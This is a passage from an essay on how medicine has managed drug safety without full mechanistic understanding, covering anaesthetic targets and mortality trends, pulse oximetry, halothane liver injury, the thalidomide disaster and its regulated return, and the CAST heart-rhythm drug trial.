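The mouse experiment shows that the GABA-A receptor matters for those two drugs, but not that it is their only target or even their main one. Kale, Goldstein and Pandit (2026), in *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?*, gathered the results of 310 laboratory studies and compared the concentrations at which each drug affected each target. Textbook examples did not fit their labels. Propofol, the standard example of a GABA drug, reached half its maximum effect on the GABA-A receptor at 5.4 micromoles per litre. It needed only 3.1 for one type of nicotinic receptor, which normally responds to the messenger acetylcholine, and 4.2 for a channel called HCN1.

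A few drugs, including etomidate, were more selective. But Kale and colleagues point out that the most selective drugs are rarely or never the ones that keep a patient unconscious through a long operation. Ketamine, for example, strongly blocks the NMDA receptor, which excites nerve cells, but a far more selective blocker of the same receptor does not anaesthetise rodents.

Genetic studies also suggest several targets. Mice without HCN1 still became unconscious, but they needed a 47 per cent higher dose. Kale and colleagues report that no single genetic change has abolished sensitivity to anaesthetics. When halothane and isoflurane, two inhaled anaesthetics, are combined, their doses add up. The two drugs compete at a potassium channel called TASK, so if that channel alone caused anaesthesia, a mixture should be weaker than the two doses added together.

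These results make a single shared target unlikely, but they do not identify the targets that matter. Experiments in a laboratory dish measure how strongly a drug affects a receptor, but not how much that effect contributes to unconsciousness. As Kale and colleagues acknowledge, an 8 per cent change in one channel could matter more than a 20 per cent change in another. The number of receptors and their location in the brain would also matter.

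Other researchers look for a common effect in the circuits that nerve cells form. *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization* (Kordas, 2026) reviews evidence that propofol and the inhaled drugs leave many cells firing but disrupt the coordination between brain regions. *Three anesthesia drugs all have the same effect in the brain* (Trafton) describes an MIT study in which three drugs that act differently on neurons all upset the brain's balance between stability and excitability. This could explain how different drugs produce the same result, but it doesn't show which molecular changes upset the balance.

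The fat theory has not disappeared either. Perkins-McVey still considers it the most influential account in pharmacology, apart from protein theories. *Developments in the Study of Inert Gas Biological Effects* summarises a newer version that combines fat and protein. Chloroform and isoflurane displace an enzyme from fatty patches in the cell membrane, which eventually opens a potassium channel.

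As of late 2026, researchers know that most anaesthetics act on several receptors and channels, and that altering some of these in mice changes the dose the animals need. They do not know which effects produce unconsciousness or how they combine. *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* likewise finds it unclear which targets matter most in patients. The better-supported view is that many targets act together, but this is still far from a full explanation, which would let someone use a drug's effects on each receptor to calculate whether a patient will be conscious.

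### The fall in deaths

Anaesthesia became much safer while this dispute went on. The largest analysis, *Perioperative and anaesthetic-related mortality in developed and developing countries* (Bainbridge, Martin and colleagues, 2012), combined 87 studies covering more than 21.4 million anaesthetics. It excluded studies with fewer than 3,000 patients because deaths are too rare for small studies to measure their rate well.

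| Deaths per million anaesthetics | Before the 1970s | 1970s–80s | 1990s–2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia the only cause | 357 | 52 | 34 |
| Anaesthesia a partial cause | 650 | 323 | 143 |
| All deaths during or soon after surgery | 10,603 | 4,533 | 1,176 |
| Anaesthesia the only cause, richer countries | 357 | 32 | 25 |
| Anaesthesia the only cause, poorer countries | no data | 101 | 141 |

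Deaths caused by anaesthesia alone fell by about 90 per cent. Patients had also become sicker on average, so safety probably improved by more than that. But Bainbridge and colleagues found no such decline in poorer countries.

Other sources give very different figures. Haller, in *Improving patient safety in medicine*, cites a rate of 1 in 249,321 for 2005, or about 4 per million, roughly an eighth of the 34 per million for the 1990s and 2000s. For the end of the nineteenth century, Haller gives 1 in 900, higher than the early rates that Harfaoui and colleagues report for either chloroform or ether.

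Much of the disagreement is about which deaths to count. Some researchers include only deaths to which an anaesthetist's error contributed, while others also include deaths from surgical causes. Some stop counting after 24 hours and others after 30 days. Doctors also have to judge whether the anaesthetic, the operation or the original illness killed the patient, and they may reasonably disagree. These differences make any single rate unreliable, and a comparison between two studies can be even less reliable. The long decline is easier to believe, because mortality declined by all three definitions that Bainbridge and colleagues used.

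### Dosing, watching and reversing

Anaesthetists learned to control drugs by measuring their effects, without being able to explain how the drugs worked. In the late 1840s the English doctor John Snow described five stages of etherisation and studied how the dose of an anaesthetic relates to its effect. In 1963 Edmond Eger described a way to measure the minimum alveolar concentration (MAC), which is the concentration in the lungs that stops half of patients from moving when a surgeon cuts. Two years later he showed that MAC stays much the same across many physical conditions and lengths of operation. Anaesthetists still use MAC to describe doses of inhaled drugs, and it lets them compare a new vapour with an old one without knowing how either works.

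Experience with dosing can save many lives by itself. Harfaoui and colleagues cite a fall in the death rate with thiopental, an injected anaesthetic, from 1 in 450 to 1 in 5,500 between 1943 and 1944. The drug had not changed, and nobody knew how it produced unconsciousness.

MAC uses movement as a proxy for awareness, but a patient who lies still may be aware of the operation. Kordas describes volunteers who stopped responding under ketamine and later reported vivid experiences. Some patients have also been aware during surgery, and Haller cites a rate in obstetric anaesthesia of 1.3 per cent in 1982, falling to 0.4 per cent by 1989. Brain monitors can help, but without an agreed account of unconsciousness, nobody can be sure they measure the right thing.

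Keeping patients alive is an easier problem. Anaesthetics can stop a person breathing, and doctors have long known that the brain does not survive for long without oxygen. Because they knew how the drugs kill, they could decide what to monitor without knowing how the drugs produce unconsciousness. The idea that anaesthetists manage without understanding therefore needs substantial qualification.

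For a long time anaesthetists monitored patients with very little equipment. In *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* (Miyasaka, Shelley and colleagues, 2021), the Japanese anaesthetist Shosuke Takahashi recalls having one heart monitor in the operating theatre and otherwise relying on his eyes, hands, ears and intermittent blood pressure readings. Aoyagi, an engineer in Tokyo, invented the pulse oximeter in 1974. It shines light of two wavelengths through a finger or ear and estimates the oxygen in the blood from the part of the signal that varies with the pulse. American companies made it practical about ten years later, and it spread quickly.

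Takahashi estimates that a heart monitor gives about 10 seconds' warning of a cardiac arrest, an oximeter about a minute, and a monitor of exhaled carbon dioxide several minutes. Those minutes are useful because the anaesthetist can reverse most of the danger by turning off the vapour, giving oxygen and ventilating the patient while the drug wears off. Newer drugs make this easier. Desflurane, for example, dissolves poorly in the body, so patients wake quickly once the anaesthetist stops giving it.

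Anaesthetists also studied their accidents. In 1987 two patients at a hospital in Kyushu, Japan, died from breathing pure nitrous oxide because the builders had arranged the oxygen and nitrous oxide pipes wrongly. Knowing exactly how nitrous oxide affects the brain would not have prevented them from dying. The deaths helped speed up Japan's national guidance on monitoring. Elsewhere, manufacturers gave the two gases connectors that do not fit each other and added devices that stop a machine from delivering too little oxygen.

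In 1985 Harvard Medical School's teaching hospitals wrote the basic precautions into minimum standards. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. The American Society of Anesthesiologists published a national standard in 1986, which European countries then used as a model.

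### How much did monitoring help?

Trials only partly support the common view that the monitors, and the oximeter in particular, caused the fall in deaths. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* (Burn, Chilton and colleagues, 2014) cites a review of randomised trials in which oximetry cut episodes of low oxygen by 33 to 67 per cent but had no statistically significant effect on deaths.

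The oximeter helps staff to notice low oxygen, which they detected in 7.9 per cent of patients with one and only 0.4 per cent without. But low oxygen is another proxy measure. Most patients recover from an episode, so halving the number of episodes would not necessarily halve the number of deaths. Burn and colleagues warn that such measures are notorious for exaggerating the benefit to patients.

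The trials were also far too small to show whether oximetry prevents deaths. Suppose anaesthesia alone kills 50 patients per million and oximetry prevents half of those deaths. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 940,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A much smaller trial that finds no effect on deaths is therefore weak evidence that oximetry saves nobody.

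Comparing death rates before and after the 1980s doesn't settle the question either. Deaths from anaesthesia alone had already fallen from 357 to 52 per million in the studies of the 1970s and 80s, and Bainbridge and colleagues note that the improvement began before the safety campaigns. Surgeons, drugs, training, antibiotics and intensive care all improved over the same decades. Total deaths around surgery fell about ninefold, almost as much as deaths from anaesthesia alone, so causes much broader than anaesthetic monitoring contributed.

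The size of the later fall also depends on the definition. In richer countries, deaths caused only by anaesthesia went from 32 to 25 per million between the 1970s–80s and the 1990s–2000s, but the margins of error overlap, so there may have been no real change. Deaths partly caused by anaesthesia fell by 64 per cent, from 234 to 85 per million. The choice of definition therefore affects how effective the monitoring standards appear.

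A rough comparison of richer and poorer countries suggests that the care around the drug matters a great deal. Burn and colleagues cite an estimate that 51 to 70 per cent of operating theatres in low-income countries lacked oximeters. The death rate in poorer countries was more than five times the rate in richer ones. The comparison can't isolate the effect of oximeters, because hospitals in poorer countries may also have fewer trained staff and more emergency patients.

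But the case for oximetry does not depend on a large effect. Burn and colleagues calculate that a hand-held device costing $250 would be worth buying in low-income countries if it prevented just 1.7 per cent of anaesthetic deaths. Doctors know that lack of oxygen kills, and the device is cheap and does little harm, so buying it seems reasonable. Anaesthetists accepted their main safety device without direct proof that it saves lives. How it works is also not fully explained. Aoyagi spent his last years looking for a complete theory of oximetry, and the device still has no standard method of calibration.

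### Halothane and the limits of watching

The British chemist Charles Suckling made halothane in 1951, and doctors worldwide began using it in 1956. Unlike ether, it did not catch fire easily, which was a great advantage in an operating theatre. In 1958 doctors recognised liver damage from the drug in a 39-year-old woman, according to *Halothane*. American regulators approved it that year despite concerns about hepatitis.

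Many patients had mild liver damage that cleared up on its own. The severe form destroyed the liver and usually killed the patient. *Chemical- and Drug-Induced Allergic, Inflammatory, and Autoimmune Diseases Via Haptenation* puts the rate of hepatitis at about 1 in 10,000 repeat exposures. At that rate, an anaesthetist could easily give the drug to 1,000 returning patients without causing a case.

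Even careful monitoring during the operation would not have revealed halothane hepatitis. *Idiosyncratic Drug-Induced Liver Injury* explains that when the damage followed a first exposure, it began about 6 to 12 days later. By then the patient was on a ward or at home, under other doctors, and jaundice after surgery can have other causes. An oximeter, had it existed, would have shown normal readings throughout the operation. The mortality figures also miss many of these deaths, because most of the studies that Bainbridge and colleagues combined stopped counting within 48 hours of surgery and would not have included a patient who died of halothane hepatitis two weeks later.

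Doctors discovered halothane's harm to the liver through published reports of individual cases. *Halothane-induced hepatitis* describes several reports, made after the drug's introduction, of fatal liver damage following surgery. American researchers published the National Halothane Study in 1966, ten years after doctors began using the drug. Someone first had to link a patient's liver failure to an anaesthetic given days or weeks earlier, which was possible only if the hospital had recorded which drug it used.

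The pattern of cases then suggested that the immune system learned to react to the drug. More than 80 per cent occurred after a second or later exposure, many patients had had a fever after their first, and a few anaesthetists became ill from breathing small amounts at work. The liver turns some halothane into a reactive compound that attaches to the liver's own proteins, and patients with the disease have antibodies against the altered proteins. Isoflurane produces less of the same compound and carries a lower risk. Researchers therefore have a good, if incomplete, explanation of how halothane damages the liver, but they still can't explain how it causes unconsciousness.

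A trial in which each patient received halothane once would have missed most of this harm, however many patients took part. To find it, researchers would have had to follow patients for weeks and through a second operation. Anaesthetists later replaced halothane with drugs that were gentler on the liver, such as isoflurane and sevoflurane. Having these substitutes made halothane much easier to withdraw. The replacements also needed monitoring. Methoxyflurane, which became popular in the 1960s, damaged the kidneys, and its makers withdrew it.

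Researchers now look for harms that take years to appear. One trial compared children who breathed an anaesthetic during hernia operations in infancy with children who had only part of the body numbed. Those who breathed the anaesthetic had no greater risk of cognitive problems at ages two and five. A second study compared children who had inhaled an anaesthetic before the age of three with their siblings, and also found no difference. The evidence for adults conflicts. In a trial of 921 patients, those with less exposure to inhaled anaesthetics had fewer problems with memory and thinking after surgery, but a study of 877 patients' records found no link. Darwish and colleagues cite two pooled analyses that also differ on whether injected anaesthetics carry a lower risk.

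## Thalidomide: a harm outside the conditions tested

In the late 1950s a West German company sold thalidomide as an exceptionally safe sleeping pill, and pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children. Unlike halothane, which damaged the patient's own liver within a week or two, thalidomide harmed the patient's unborn child, and the damage showed only at birth, months later.

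### The claim of complete safety

Researchers at Chemie Grünenthal made thalidomide in 1954 while looking for an antibiotic. It did nothing to bacteria, but it put about 60 per cent of patients to sleep, as Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape recount in *Unlocking a dark past* (2018). Its great attraction was that an overdose did not seem to be fatal. In 1956 the company's researchers reported that mice survived doses of more than 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Phenobarbitone, a common sedative of the time, killed half the mice given it at 300 milligrams per kilogram.

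Botting's *The History of Thalidomide* (2002) faults this evidence because nobody had measured how much of the drug reached the animals' blood. Thalidomide barely dissolves in water, so the mice may have absorbed very little. George Somers, chief pharmacologist at Distillers, which sold the drug in Britain, raised this possibility in print. He later gave mice a finely ground version in sugar solution and found it highly toxic. Grünenthal had just put a similar syrup on sale for children.

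The evidence from people was no better. An early clinical report covered 300 patients, with no comparison group and no statement of how long they had taken the drug. Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before it went on sale. Grünenthal maintains that it tested the drug by the standards of the time, and Vargesson (2015), in *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*, notes that people still dispute exactly which tests it did. But Botting points out that a researcher who described the sedative meprobamate in 1954 had fed it to rats for 15 months, mated them and examined their young. This study shows that Grünenthal could have run such a test, though it doesn't prove that every company did.

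The company launched the pill in October 1957 under the name Contergan, and Germans could buy it without a prescription. Its advertising called the drug "as harmless as a sugar cookie", according to DW, the German broadcaster. By 1960 West Germans were taking a million doses a day, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Vargesson says it was sold in 46 countries, while a University of Münster report cited by DW gives more than 70. The drug also relieved nausea, and the company's leaflets recommended it to pregnant women.

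### From nerve damage to birth defects

The first signs of harm were in adults. From April 1959 Grünenthal's representatives heard from doctors and pharmacists about patients with tingling and abnormally cold hands and feet. That October a neurologist named Voss, who had seen nerve damage in three people after a year on the drug, asked the company whether thalidomide could be the cause. Grünenthal replied that "no such side effects have come to our notice". On 31 December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* printed a letter from Leslie Florence, a doctor in Scotland, about four more patients. They had taken thalidomide for 18 months to two years, whereas the animals in the company's 1956 paper had taken it for 30 days. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 known cases, and Grünenthal had to take steps to make the drug prescription-only.

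Meanwhile doctors were seeing babies with phocomelia, in which the long bones of the arms or legs are short or missing, so that a hand or foot grows close to the body. A Munich gynaecologist who described a case in 1959 found nothing like it in records going back to 1913 at a Bavarian institution for disabled children. In September 1960 two paediatricians presented the cases of two babies born on consecutive days in the same small town. No one in Germany made a convincing case against the drug until more than a year later.

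The paediatrician Hans Weicker came close to identifying the cause in August 1961. He had collected 20 case histories, five of which mentioned Contergan. He reasoned that if the drug was to blame, other countries that used it should have the same malformations. Someone had told him that Americans used it widely, so he wrote to hospitals across the United States. Only one centre, in Cincinnati, reported any cases, and Weicker dropped the idea. But the drug was not on sale in the United States, and the American company giving out samples of it was based in Cincinnati, so the replies supported his theory.

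In Hamburg, another paediatrician, Widukind Lenz, was questioning parents, and in November 1961 he found two more mothers who had taken Contergan. Weicker rechecked his growing collection and found 34. Lenz wrote to Grünenthal on 16 November, the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* published the suspicion on the 26th, and the company withdrew the drug the next day, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* (Coca, Coca-Asensio and Esteban Bueno, 2022).

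William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had linked the malformations to thalidomide five months earlier. Between 4 May and 8 June 1961 he saw three babies with similar malformations at a hospital where he had never seen such a case before. Thalidomide was the only drug listed in the mothers' case notes, and on 13 June he persuaded the hospital to stop using it. McBride worked from written records of what each woman took, while Lenz relied largely on parents' memories. But a professor of pharmacology declined to pay for an animal study on so little evidence, and Distillers did not receive McBride's warning from its Australian representatives until 21 November.

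The figure of 10,000 children is rough. Vargesson reports that up to 40 per cent of babies with severe damage died in infancy, and nobody knows how many pregnancies ended in miscarriage or how many women took the drug. Spain was among the last countries to ban it, and its authorities denied for more than 30 years that anyone had sold it there. Coca and colleagues cite an estimate of 1,500 to 3,000 affected births in Spain, but there is no official register to check it against.

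### Why the checks missed it

Thalidomide can damage an embryo if the mother takes it between about day 20 and day 36 after fertilisation. A single 50-milligram tablet in that window can be enough, according to Asatsuma-Okumura, Ito and Handa (2020), in *Molecular Mechanisms of the Teratogenic Effects of Thalidomide*. The injury depends on the day, with the ears at risk first, then the arms, then the legs. The window opens less than a week after a missed period, so some women took the drug before they knew they were pregnant. The baby was born almost eight months after the dose. A woman who took the same pills a few weeks later could have a healthy child, which is one reason Josef Warkany, a leading expert on birth defects, still doubted the connection between the drug and the birth defects in April 1962. He was finally convinced because the epidemic ended after the drug left the market.

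Harm was common when the drug was taken within those few weeks. In a letter to *The Lancet* in December 1961, McBride reported severe malformations in almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide during pregnancy, against about 1.5 per cent with malformations of any kind among babies in general. If the risk was 1 in 5, following 14 exposed pregnancies to birth would have given about a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one affected baby (1 − 0.8^14). McBride's figure rests on few births, but even at a risk of 1 in 20, following 59 pregnancies would have given a 95 per cent chance. Unlike halothane hepatitis, which was hard to find because it was rare, thalidomide's harm was hard to find because nobody was following the people in whom it was frequent. Even a million men taking the drug safely would have provided no evidence about this harm.

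The species that persuaded Grünenthal the drug was safe would have been poor guides to its danger to the fetus even if the company had tested pregnant animals. Kowalski, Caldas-Garcia and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy*, report that mice do not develop the typical malformations even at 4,000 milligrams per kilogram, while 0.5 milligrams per kilogram is enough to cause them in humans. Rats do not usually develop the limb defects either.

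### What Frances Kelsey asked for

Richardson-Merrell, the American licensee, applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in September 1960. The agency gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had started work there the month before. She recalled in an oral history on the FDA's website that her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be an easy application to review. At the time, a drug was approved automatically if the agency did not object within 60 days.

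Kelsey and two other reviewers, a chemist and a pharmacologist, all found gaps in Merrell's application. It made glowing claims for the drug, but many of the roughly 30 doctors' reports behind them were closer to testimonials than to studies. The pharmacologist also asked whether the animals had absorbed the drug. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes how Kelsey told Merrell on 10 November, just before the deadline, that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period. She did the same with later submissions.

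Early in 1961 Kelsey read Florence's letter about nerve damage, which Merrell had not mentioned to her. She wondered whether a drug that injured an adult's nerves after a few months might also injure a fetus, which could be exposed for up to nine. Her colleagues had recently learned that newborn babies could not break down chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that adults tolerated. Merrell had studied thalidomide's use in pregnancy only in the late stages, to make women more comfortable. The FDA asked for case histories of women who had taken it throughout pregnancy.

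The company had none. Its representative, Joseph Murray, argued that with so many people taking the drug, someone would have noticed any problem. Doctors had noticed the malformations but had not yet connected them with the drug. Merrell refused to run a study and offered a warning on the label instead.

Kelsey did not foresee missing arms and legs. She described her objections as largely theoretical and said the news from Germany surprised her. She needed only to see that people would use the drug in pregnancy and that nobody had shown it was safe there. She was also lucky that the German reports came when they did. The FDA had accepted warnings like Merrell's on other drugs, and might eventually have accepted this one if the reports had come a year later. Merrell withdrew its application on 8 March 1962.

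Even so, the drug had reached American patients. Merrell had sent samples to more than 1,000 doctors and told some of them that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. Botting puts the number of patients at about 20,000. When the German news came, the company at first warned only the 30 or 40 doctors named in its application. The FDA did not obtain the full list until April 1962, and then sent inspectors to each doctor. They found about 17 affected births, roughly half of them to women who had obtained the drug abroad. Kelsey thought there might be others, since doctors had handed out the pills casually. The episode helped push a stricter drug law through Congress that year.

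### The restricted return

In 1965 doctors reported that thalidomide relieved erythema nodosum leprosum, a painful inflammatory complication of leprosy. The FDA approved it for that use in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in 2006. No one could explain how it worked at the time of either approval, but regulators knew by then whom it harmed, at what stage of pregnancy and how badly, so they could write rules aimed at that danger.

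American doctors and pharmacies must be certified before they can prescribe or dispense thalidomide. According to NCODA (2026), a US cancer-care organisation, the doctor completes a survey each month to get an authorisation number, and the pharmacy may then supply at most 28 days' worth, with no refills, and only if the patient has a week's pills or fewer left. Women who could become pregnant take two pregnancy tests before they start, one a week for the first month, and one every two to four weeks after that, according to Mahesri, Sarpatwari and colleagues. In Britain, emc's *Information for Patients & Healthcare Professionals* (2025) also tells men to use condoms if a partner is pregnant, or could become pregnant and is not using effective contraception. The FDA kept the US restrictions when it approved a generic version in 2026.

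Brazil shows how much depends on carrying out such rules. It approved thalidomide for leprosy in 1965 but published detailed controls only decades later. *The organization, weaknesses, and challenges of the control of thalidomide in Brazil* (De Jesus, Santana and Leite, 2020) counts 33 affected Brazilian births between 1969 and 1995, out of 34 reported in South America. Some women took pills meant for someone else. In 2005 a woman who did not know she was pregnant took her husband's, and in 2006 a 17-year-old who had taken her mother's myeloma medicine gave birth to twins with malformations. According to Asatsuma-Okumura and colleagues, the packet carried a picture warning pregnant women not to take the drug, but some people who could not read mistook it for a contraceptive.

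Brazil's 2011 rules resemble the American ones, with pregnancy tests, trained pharmacists and a 30-day limit. Yet officials received reports of five more exposed pregnancies between 2015 and 2018. De Jesus and colleagues found that the health ministry had never set up the national patient register that the rules require, and that some clinics were dispensing the drug without accreditation. The true number of exposures could therefore be higher.

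Researchers have tried to fill the gap by tracking birth defects. *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil* reports 3.10 births per 10,000 with thalidomide-like limb defects in 2000–2008, up from 1.92 in 1982–1999. The increase suggests a problem but does not prove one. The researchers looked closely at the births of 2007 and 2008 and found two suspected cases, but both mothers denied taking the drug.

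### Cereblon and SALL4

Hiroshi Handa's group in Japan found the drug's main target in 2010. They fixed thalidomide to tiny beads, exposed the beads to proteins and looked at which proteins stuck. One was cereblon, whose function was then unknown. It turned out to belong to a complex that tags other proteins for the cell to destroy. The group then gave zebrafish and chick embryos an altered cereblon that thalidomide cannot bind, and the drug no longer caused its usual defects.

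Later work showed that thalidomide and its relatives sit in a pocket of cereblon and cause it to bind proteins it doesn't normally bind, which the cell then destroys. In 2014 two groups found that lenalidomide, a close relative of thalidomide, works against myeloma cells mainly by causing the loss of two proteins called Ikaros and Aiolos. The benefit and the harm therefore both depend on cereblon.

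That left the question of which protein's loss stops a limb from growing. In 2018 Katherine Donovan and colleagues in Boston treated human embryonic stem cells with thalidomide and two related drugs, lenalidomide and pomalidomide, and measured which proteins disappeared. Only SALL4 disappeared with all three drugs. SALL4 switches on genes that an embryo needs to build its limbs. People with one faulty copy of the SALL4 gene can have malformations so similar to those caused by thalidomide that doctors have mistaken some of them for thalidomide victims.

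The discovery also largely explains why thalidomide does not cause limb defects in mice. Mouse cereblon differs from the human form at a critical point, so the drug does not make it bind the extra proteins. When researchers changed that point in live mice, thalidomide killed some fetuses but still caused no limb defects. Mouse SALL4 differs from the human form too, and Donovan's team found that the drug destroyed it only when they made it more human-like and combined it with human cereblon. Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape wanted the experiment repeated in a living mouse with both changes before they would call the link proved. Thalidomide also destroys many other proteins, some of which may contribute to the birth defects or the nerve damage.

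### Would an explanation have prevented it?

Rodríguez-Pérez and Rape conclude that the case shows the importance of understanding a drug's molecular targets before selling it. If anyone had known in 1957 that thalidomide destroys SALL4, and that embryos need SALL4 to grow limbs, the danger would have been plain. But they would have needed the whole chain from the drug to the limb defects. If Grünenthal had discovered only the link to cereblon, it would have known just that its pill bound a protein of unknown function. Researchers took eight more years to get from cereblon to SALL4, even though they already knew what harm they were trying to explain. A rule requiring such an explanation before sale would also have kept thalidomide from myeloma patients for years after 2006. The explanation's practical value now is in designing new drugs that act through cereblon, because chemists can check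 whether a candidate destroys SALL4.

Testing in rabbits would have revealed the harm much sooner. Somers began giving thalidomide to pregnant rabbits in November 1961 and by the following April had published the finding that their young had shortened front legs. Botting is certain that tests under the British rules of the early 1960s, which called for a rodent and a rabbit, would have detected the harm. Botting is defending animal experiments against their opponents, but the rabbit result is strong evidence regardless of why it is cited.

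Still, in 1957 nobody knew which animal was the right one. Kowalski and colleagues' survey shows how much the answer varies, even among three closely related drugs:

| Animal | Thalidomide | Lenalidomide | Pomalidomide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | no limb defects | no effect | malformations |
| Rabbit | limb defects, embryo deaths | embryo deaths, no malformations | limb and heart defects |
| Monkey | limb defects | limb defects | not reported |
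| Chicken | limb defects | malformations | no malformations |
| Zebrafish | fin defects | malformations | no malformations |

A laboratory that relied on rats would have passed two of these drugs, and one that relied on chickens would have passed pomalidomide. Careless work could also have hidden the harm. Thalidomide breaks down quickly in alkaline solution, and some researchers in the 1960s probably gave their animals only the inactive breakdown products. Rats often eat deformed pups overnight, and many affected embryos die in the womb, so a researcher who looked only at the surviving litter might have seen nothing wrong. Testing several species and examining the womb carefully would probably have been enough to reveal the harm. A quick test in one species might have missed it and made the claim of safety more convincing.

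A register of birth defects could have shortened the epidemic, though it could not have prevented the first cases. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, found the new malformations in 0.17 per cent of Hamburg's newborns, and Lenz estimated that severe limb defects there had risen about tenfold. In a city with 20,000 births a year, that would mean a jump from about 3 cases to 34, which chance could not explain. But the register would have had to record each type of defect separately. Lenz and Knapp found no increase in other malformations, so if 1.5 per cent of babies normally have some defect, the city's total would have risen only from about 300 to 330. Chance alone would produce a rise that large roughly one year in 25.

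The alarm would not have shown the cause. Weicker had 20 cases and still ruled out thalidomide, partly because Germans could buy it without leaving any record. Even after a register had led someone to the drug and the company had stopped selling it, affected babies would have continued to be born for almost eight months, because their mothers had already taken the pills.

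## Heart-rhythm drugs: a good explanation and a fatal outcome

In the 1980s doctors gave many heart attack survivors drugs to steady the heartbeat, because they had good evidence that an unsteady beat could kill. The makers knew what these drugs did to the heart, and any cardiologist could confirm the effect on a monitor, whereas Grünenthal had sold thalidomide without knowing how it acted on the body. Yet when researchers compared two of the heart-rhythm drugs with a placebo, patients on the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on the placebo.

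### The case for suppressing extra beats

A heart attack often damages the heart's muscle and electrical system. Afterwards the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, may produce extra beats by contracting before it has filled. Most of these beats do no harm, but one can occasionally set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the heart from pumping. The patient soon dies unless someone restarts the heart with an electric shock.

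In *The Fundamental Antagonism*, the philosopher of medicine Bennett Holman (2015) reviews several kinds of evidence cardiologists had that extra heartbeats were dangerous. Patients with extra beats were more likely to die, even after researchers allowed for the damage to their hearts. Some patients were wearing portable monitors when they died, and the recordings showed that an extra beat could trigger a fast, erratic rhythm.

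Drug companies already had drugs that suppressed extra beats. If those beats could trigger sudden death, the drugs should prevent it. In the words of Sensible Medicine, a newsletter by doctors, it "made perfect sense that suppressing bad things would help people". Doctors used such drugs for about a decade before anyone ran a large trial to see whether patients lived longer.

Bernard Lown, the cardiologist who did most to promote the theory, wanted to treat far fewer people than the manufacturers hoped to reach. In a 1978 lecture he told colleagues that extra beats were common and that most people who had them needed only reassurance. He sorted rhythm disturbances into five grades and thought the drugs were worth their risks only in the two most severe grades. Holman estimated that this would have excluded nearly 85 per cent of the manufacturers' intended patients.

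### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The US National Institutes of Health organised the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to test whether the drugs saved lives. Enrolment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Many doctors were so confident in the drugs that ethicists argued over whether giving half the patients a placebo was acceptable.

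The patients had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. They all first took one of the drugs for a short period, and only those whose extra beats declined went on to the randomised stage. That stage compared survival among patients whose proxy measure had already improved.

In April 1989 an advisory committee saw in the results so far a large difference in deaths between the two groups. When its members learned which group was which, they found the extra deaths were among patients on encainide or flecainide. The investigators stopped giving both drugs. Patients had been in the trial for ten months on average.

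The final analysis covered 1,498 patients, of whom 755 had taken one of the two drugs and 743 a placebo. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final death counts, and *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) quotes the earlier ones from 1989.

| Count | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989: death or cardiac arrest from arrhythmia | 33 of 730 | 9 of 725 | 3.6 |
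| 1989: death from any cause | 56 of 730 | 22 of 725 | 2.5 |
| Final: death from arrhythmia | 43 of 755 | 16 of 743 | 2.6 |
| Final: death from any cause | 63 of 755 | 26 of 743 | 2.4 |

People usually quote the trial as showing 2.5 times the total mortality and 3.6 times the arrhythmic deaths. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) attributes those ratios to all 1,498 patients, but the ratios match the 1989 counts. The final ratios are a little lower, though they support the same conclusion. Such a drop is common when investigators stop a trial at a moment when the difference looks large.

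*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (American College of Cardiology, 2010) reports that one year after joining the trial, 95 per cent of patients on placebo were alive, compared with 90 per cent of those on a drug. That is about one extra death for every 20 people treated for a year. A doctor with 20 such patients would on average have seen two deaths instead of one, and would probably have blamed both on the patients' earlier heart attacks. Fainting, new heart attacks and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so these milder problems would not have revealed the danger either.

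The comparison may understate the harm. Of the first 91 deaths, 41 came in the two weeks or so when every patient was taking a drug, and the investigators left them out of the comparison because there was no placebo group. A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial because cardiologists thought it was the mildest. This time the investigators gave some patients a placebo in the opening weeks too, and 17 patients died on moricizine, compared with 3 on placebo. They stopped that part of the trial in August 1991.

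Nobody knows how many people the drugs killed outside the trial. Holman gives a range of 240,000 to 700,000 deaths in the United States during the 1980s from a wider class of rhythm drugs, but doesn't explain how the range was calculated. At the extra risk seen in CAST, even 240,000 deaths would require nearly five million patient-years of treatment. Sung and Holman (2023), in *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation*, give a looser estimate of tens, if not hundreds, of thousands of deaths.

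### Why fewer extra beats meant more deaths

CAST showed that removing extra beats with these drugs did more harm than good, but it did not disprove the theory that extra beats can trigger a fatal rhythm. Counting extra beats can show that a drug has removed one danger, but not whether it has created another.

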